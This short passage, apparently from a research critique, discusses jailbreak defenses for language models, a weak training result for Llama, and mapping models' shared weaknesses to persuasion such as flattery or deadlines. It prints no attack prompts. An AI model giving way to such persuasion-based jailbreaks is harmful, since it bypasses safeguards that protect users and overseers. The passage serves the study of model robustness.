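Two points is a small gain, and this kind of defense is easy to copy because it leaves the model unchanged. The poor results for Llama in the training experiment suggest that copying a training recipe would be riskier. The attacks were also general jailbreaks, not sorted by persuasion technique. Two models could be close together on this map because they refuse the same subjects, yet respond differently to flattery or a deadline. Building the map from matched persuasive and control prompts would show whether nearby models share weaknesses to persuasion.
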